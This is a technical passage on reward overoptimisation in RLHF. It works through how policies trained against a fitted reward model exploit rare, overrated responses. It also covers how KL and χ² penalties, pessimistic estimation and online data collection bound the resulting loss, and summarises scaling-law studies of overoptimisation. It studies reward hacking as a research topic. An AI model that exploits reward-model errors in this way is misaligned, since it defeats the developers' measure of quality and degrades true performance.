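The same thing happens when developers weaken the KL penalty. Let 1 per cent of the language model's responses be good, with a reward of 3, and let nearly all the rest have a reward of 0. The best KL-penalised policy for the fitted reward then behaves as follows:

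| τ | Good responses | Overrated response | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.0% | 0.0001% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 16.9% | 0.01% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 79.9% | 0.4% | 2.42 | 2.38 |
| 0.4 | 93.5% | 1.4% | 2.87 | 2.74 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 7.3% | 3.13 | 2.41 |
| 0.2 | 31.2% | 68.8% | 4.38 | −2.50 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 5.00 | −5.00 |

The reward model is the same in every row. As τ falls, the fitted reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks and then collapses.

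### Error on the responses the policy writes

The argument works if the fitted reward is accurate on the responses that matter for choosing a policy. Let J(π) be the average true reward of policy π and Ĵ(π) its average fitted reward. Let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest fitted reward. Then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The loss, or regret, is therefore at most the average error on the best policy's responses plus the average error on the trained policy's responses. (The unknown constant for each prompt cancels between the outer brackets.)

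To connect these errors to the training data, define the concentrability coefficient of a policy as

C(π) = the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of π(y) / μ(y),

where μ(y) is the probability of response y in the data. If the mean squared error on the data is ε, the typical error on the policy's responses is at most √(C(π)ε). In the example, a policy that always writes good responses has a coefficient of 100, so its typical error is at most √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1. For a policy that always writes the overrated response, the coefficient is a million and the bound is 10, which is exactly the error.

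For a fixed data distribution, a small enough average error does guarantee low regret. If every response has a probability of at least p_min in the data and the mean squared error is ε, the error on any one response is at most √(ε/p_min). But limiting every error to 0.1 in the example would require a mean squared error of at most 0.00000001. For 100-token responses, of which there are about 10^470, it would have to be below 10^−472. No threshold above zero is small enough for every data distribution, because a large error on a rare enough response can still leave the average below the threshold.

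### What a divergence penalty changes

A KL penalty alone doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the overrated response is ten times rarer and the reward model overrates it by 31.6 instead of 10. The mean squared error is still 0.0001, but the response's score is now 26.6. With τ = 1, the best KL-penalised policy produces it more than 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent before, because the response's weight falls only in proportion to its rarity but grows exponentially with its score.

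The penalty does give a guarantee if developers also limit the scores. If all scores for a prompt lie within a range D, the best penalised policy can't make any response more than e^(D/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does. Wu and colleagues prove this for D = 1. If the data also come from the reference policy, this bound limits the concentrability coefficient. With D = 5 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, the bound on the typical error is 0.12 at τ = 1 but 1.5 at τ = 0.5.

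Other penalties more strongly discourage raising the probability of rare responses. The χ² divergence is the average, over the reference policy's responses, of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)². Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 10 per cent gives a KL divergence of about 1.06 but a χ² divergence of about 10,000.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the χ² divergence to bound the change in true reward. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation there. If the new policy writes only responses that the reference policy can write, its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

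ρs − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − s²),

where s is its average fitted reward. The correlation in the table's example is 0.9994. Converted back to the original units, the bound guarantees a gain of 2.35 at τ = 0.5 but permits a loss of 2.53 at τ = 0.2. These match the actual changes because the example has only three kinds of response. In practice, developers can't calculate ρ without knowing the true reward, so they have to assume a value.

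*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a wider family of penalties, including the sum of KL and χ² divergence. With this sum as the penalty, a response's probability relative to the reference rises roughly in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. At τ = 0.01, the best policy in the example writes good responses 99.98 per cent of the time and the overrated one 0.02 per cent, for an average true reward of 3.00. The overrated response makes up half of the policy's output only when τ falls to about 0.000002.

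### A greedy policy that keeps failing

Developers can't solve the problem just by adding data of the wrong kind. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the error on the recorded comparisons tends to zero, yet the greedy policy, which always writes the response with the highest fitted reward, keeps failing. The reward is linear, with true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward |
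|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B and one is between B and C. The comparisons of A and B determine the second weight, so the average error over the dataset goes to zero as n grows. Only the comparison of B and C gives information about the first weight. B wins it with probability σ(−1) = 0.269, and when it does, the estimated first weight is positive. A then scores higher than D, and B higher than C, so the greedy policy writes A or B and earns at least 1 less reward than D would. For large n, the expected loss is therefore at least 0.27. Zhu and colleagues state a weaker bound of 0.1 for every n above 1.

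This doesn't contradict consistency, because the number of comparisons between B and C doesn't grow with n, so their share of the dataset falls. If the share stayed at 1 per cent, 10,000 records would include 100 such comparisons, and the chance of B winning at least half of them would be below 0.003 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic method instead. It considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data and judges each policy by the lowest average reward that any of them gives it. For a single response with features φ, this lowest value is

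η̂ · (φ − v) − f × √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v)),

where η̂ contains the fitted weights, Σ is the matrix of feature differences from the linear estimation bound, and v is a reference list of features. The factor f shrinks like 1/√n if λ is small enough.

With v = 0, the square root is about √n for A, so A's penalty never disappears. It is about 1 for D, so D's penalty shrinks to zero as n grows, even though no rater has seen D. With high probability, the weights considered include the true ones, in which case A's lowest value is at most its true reward of −0.9. D's lowest value approaches 0.1, so the method chooses D once n is large enough.

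The proof needs good coverage only for the best policy. If the true weights are among those considered, the chosen policy's true reward is at least its lowest value under those weights, which is at least the best policy's lowest value. The regret is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true reward and its own lowest value. Greedy selection has no such guarantee, because the data may poorly cover the policy it selects.

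The choice of v matters because comparisons reveal only differences in reward between responses. In the earlier example where every recorded response was formal, v can be the features of an incorrect formal response. The penalty for a correct formal response is then small, but the penalty for an informal one grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

A pessimistic method may reject a good response because the data cover it poorly. It also guards only against uncertainty in the estimate, not against a bias that all raters share.

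Zhu and colleagues note that, for neural networks, developers may not be able to compute the pessimistic value directly. They suggest that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy plays a similar role by keeping the policy close to responses in the data. This works only to the extent that the data cover the reference policy's responses, and the penalty doesn't account for how well the data cover each departure from that policy.

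### When greedy use of the estimate is enough

Wu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for KL-penalised training. They prove that developers can use the maximum likelihood reward without a pessimistic correction. A penalised policy changes smoothly with the reward, so a small error can't switch all its output to another response. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their true reward gap is 1 and τ = 1. Overestimating the gap by 0.1 lowers the penalised reward by about 0.001, and overestimating it by 0.2 lowers it by about 0.004. The loss grows with the square of the error, so the number of comparisons they require grows like 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted loss.

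For a fixed dataset and rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem requires

(6/τ) × e^(2/τ + 1) × coverage coefficient × log(M/δ)/ε

comparisons, where M is the number of candidate rewards. The coverage coefficient resembles concentrability but applies to pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy. With a million candidates, 95 per cent confidence, a permitted loss of 0.01 and a coverage coefficient of 1, the requirement is:

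| τ | Largest possible increase in a response's probability | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 203,000 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 3.0 billion |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 133 trillion |

These numbers are upper bounds and may be far too high. Still, the guarantee is useful mainly when the penalty allows little optimisation. It also doesn't apply to the example with responses A to D, because D never appears in those data and the coverage coefficient is infinite if the reference policy ever produces D. Zhu and colleagues judge the policy by its true reward alone, whereas Wu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty.

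Collecting comparisons during training makes greedy use of the estimate safer. In each round of the online version of their method, raters compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, then the reward model is refitted and the policy updated. If the reward model overrates a response enough for the policy to write it often, raters soon see it. At τ = 0.2 in the opening example, the policy writes the overrated response 69 per cent of the time, and raters would prefer an ordinary response to it 99.3 per cent of the time. Underrated responses also keep appearing, because the KL penalty keeps their probability above zero.

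Wu and colleagues prove that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than log T, which only doubles as T goes from a thousand to a million. The constant in this bound again contains e^(1/τ), and the proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. A bound on total regret still allows serious mistakes in early rounds, so it is more reassuring for experiments than for a system already in use.

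*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* extends the log T result to other penalties, but its proof is for a method that adds a bonus to the rewards of uncertain responses. It also analyses a method that collects more comparisons where a small change in reward would most affect the policy, and proves that this method's regret eventually falls like 1/T. Neither proof covers greedy use of the estimate, although greedy sampling performed competitively in the paper's simulations, which used linear rewards and ten possible responses.

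### Early measurements of overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimisation proceeds. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the response it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against each small model and tracked the gold score.

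The gold score typically rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the results:

- Choosing the best of n responses: gold score = d(α − βd).
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. In the formula for choosing the best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance the policy can move before the gold score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

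Random errors alone wouldn't necessarily make the gold score fall. Suppose the fitted reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, each extra point of fitted reward comes with 0.8 extra points of gold reward on average, however high the score. Since the measured gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward models' errors had some other form. They may have been rare and extreme, like the one in the opening example.

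More comparisons generally raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β change with the amount of data.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score achievable at a given KL divergence. It only made training converge earlier, with much the same effect as early stopping, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve a similar gain, so no single KL limit is safe for every method.

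The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true standard for methods such as DPO, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted their win rates. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow the exact formula.

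### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for the effect of data. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of responses suitable. A policy that may diverge from the reference by at most K, after developers collect n comparisons, can improve the average reward by at most

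s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pn))).

The data limit the policy because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn suit a given prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pn. The highest of k independent normal rewards with standard deviation s is typically at most about s√(2 log k) above the average. If s = 1 and p = 0.01, the maximum gain is about 3.3 with 10,000 comparisons, 4.5 with a million and 5.4 with 100 million.

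Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons can come within a factor of √2 of this limit when both K and the amount of data are large. They conclude that K should grow like log(pn), which means raising K by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in comparisons. For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is about log N − 1, so the number of candidate responses can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

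Assuming that rewards are independent is a strong assumption, because it means that judging one response reveals nothing about responses raters haven't seen. If the reward were correctly modeled as linear, comparisons of a limited set of responses could determine its weights. The policy could then find better responses that no rater had compared, so the theorem's limit wouldn't apply.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward that each model reached was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log n). This curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96 per cent with Bradley–Terry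 noise.

The experiment gives strong evidence that gains slow sharply as data grow, since curves proportional to n or √n fitted much worse. The evidence that gains follow √(log n) is weaker. A curve in log n fitted the smallest model about as well, and slightly better with noisy labels, although tests favoured √(log n) for the larger models with noise-free labels. Aouad and colleagues also used the true reward to find each peak, which developers who rely on human raters can't do. They didn't use human preferences or train a policy in their experiments.

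### More data and stronger optimisation

If the mean squared error goes to zero as the data grow, and developers keep the policy's concentrability coefficient below a fixed limit, the regret goes to zero too. If optimisation becomes stronger as the data grow, the coefficient also grows, and the guarantee requires the product of the coefficient and the mean squared error to go to zero.

Best-of-N selection makes the difference easy to calculate, because it can't make any response more than N times as likely. Suppose the data come from the same language model and the mean squared error is 1,000/n after n comparisons. The typical error on the selected responses is then at most √(1,000N/n):

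| Comparisons, n | N fixed at 16 | N = n/1,000 | N = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 million | 0.04 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 0.004 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

If N is fixed, the bound shrinks as data accumulate. If N grows in proportion to n, the bound never improves, even though the reward model's average error tends to zero. The true reward may still rise, as it did in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, but the falling average error no longer guarantees that it will.
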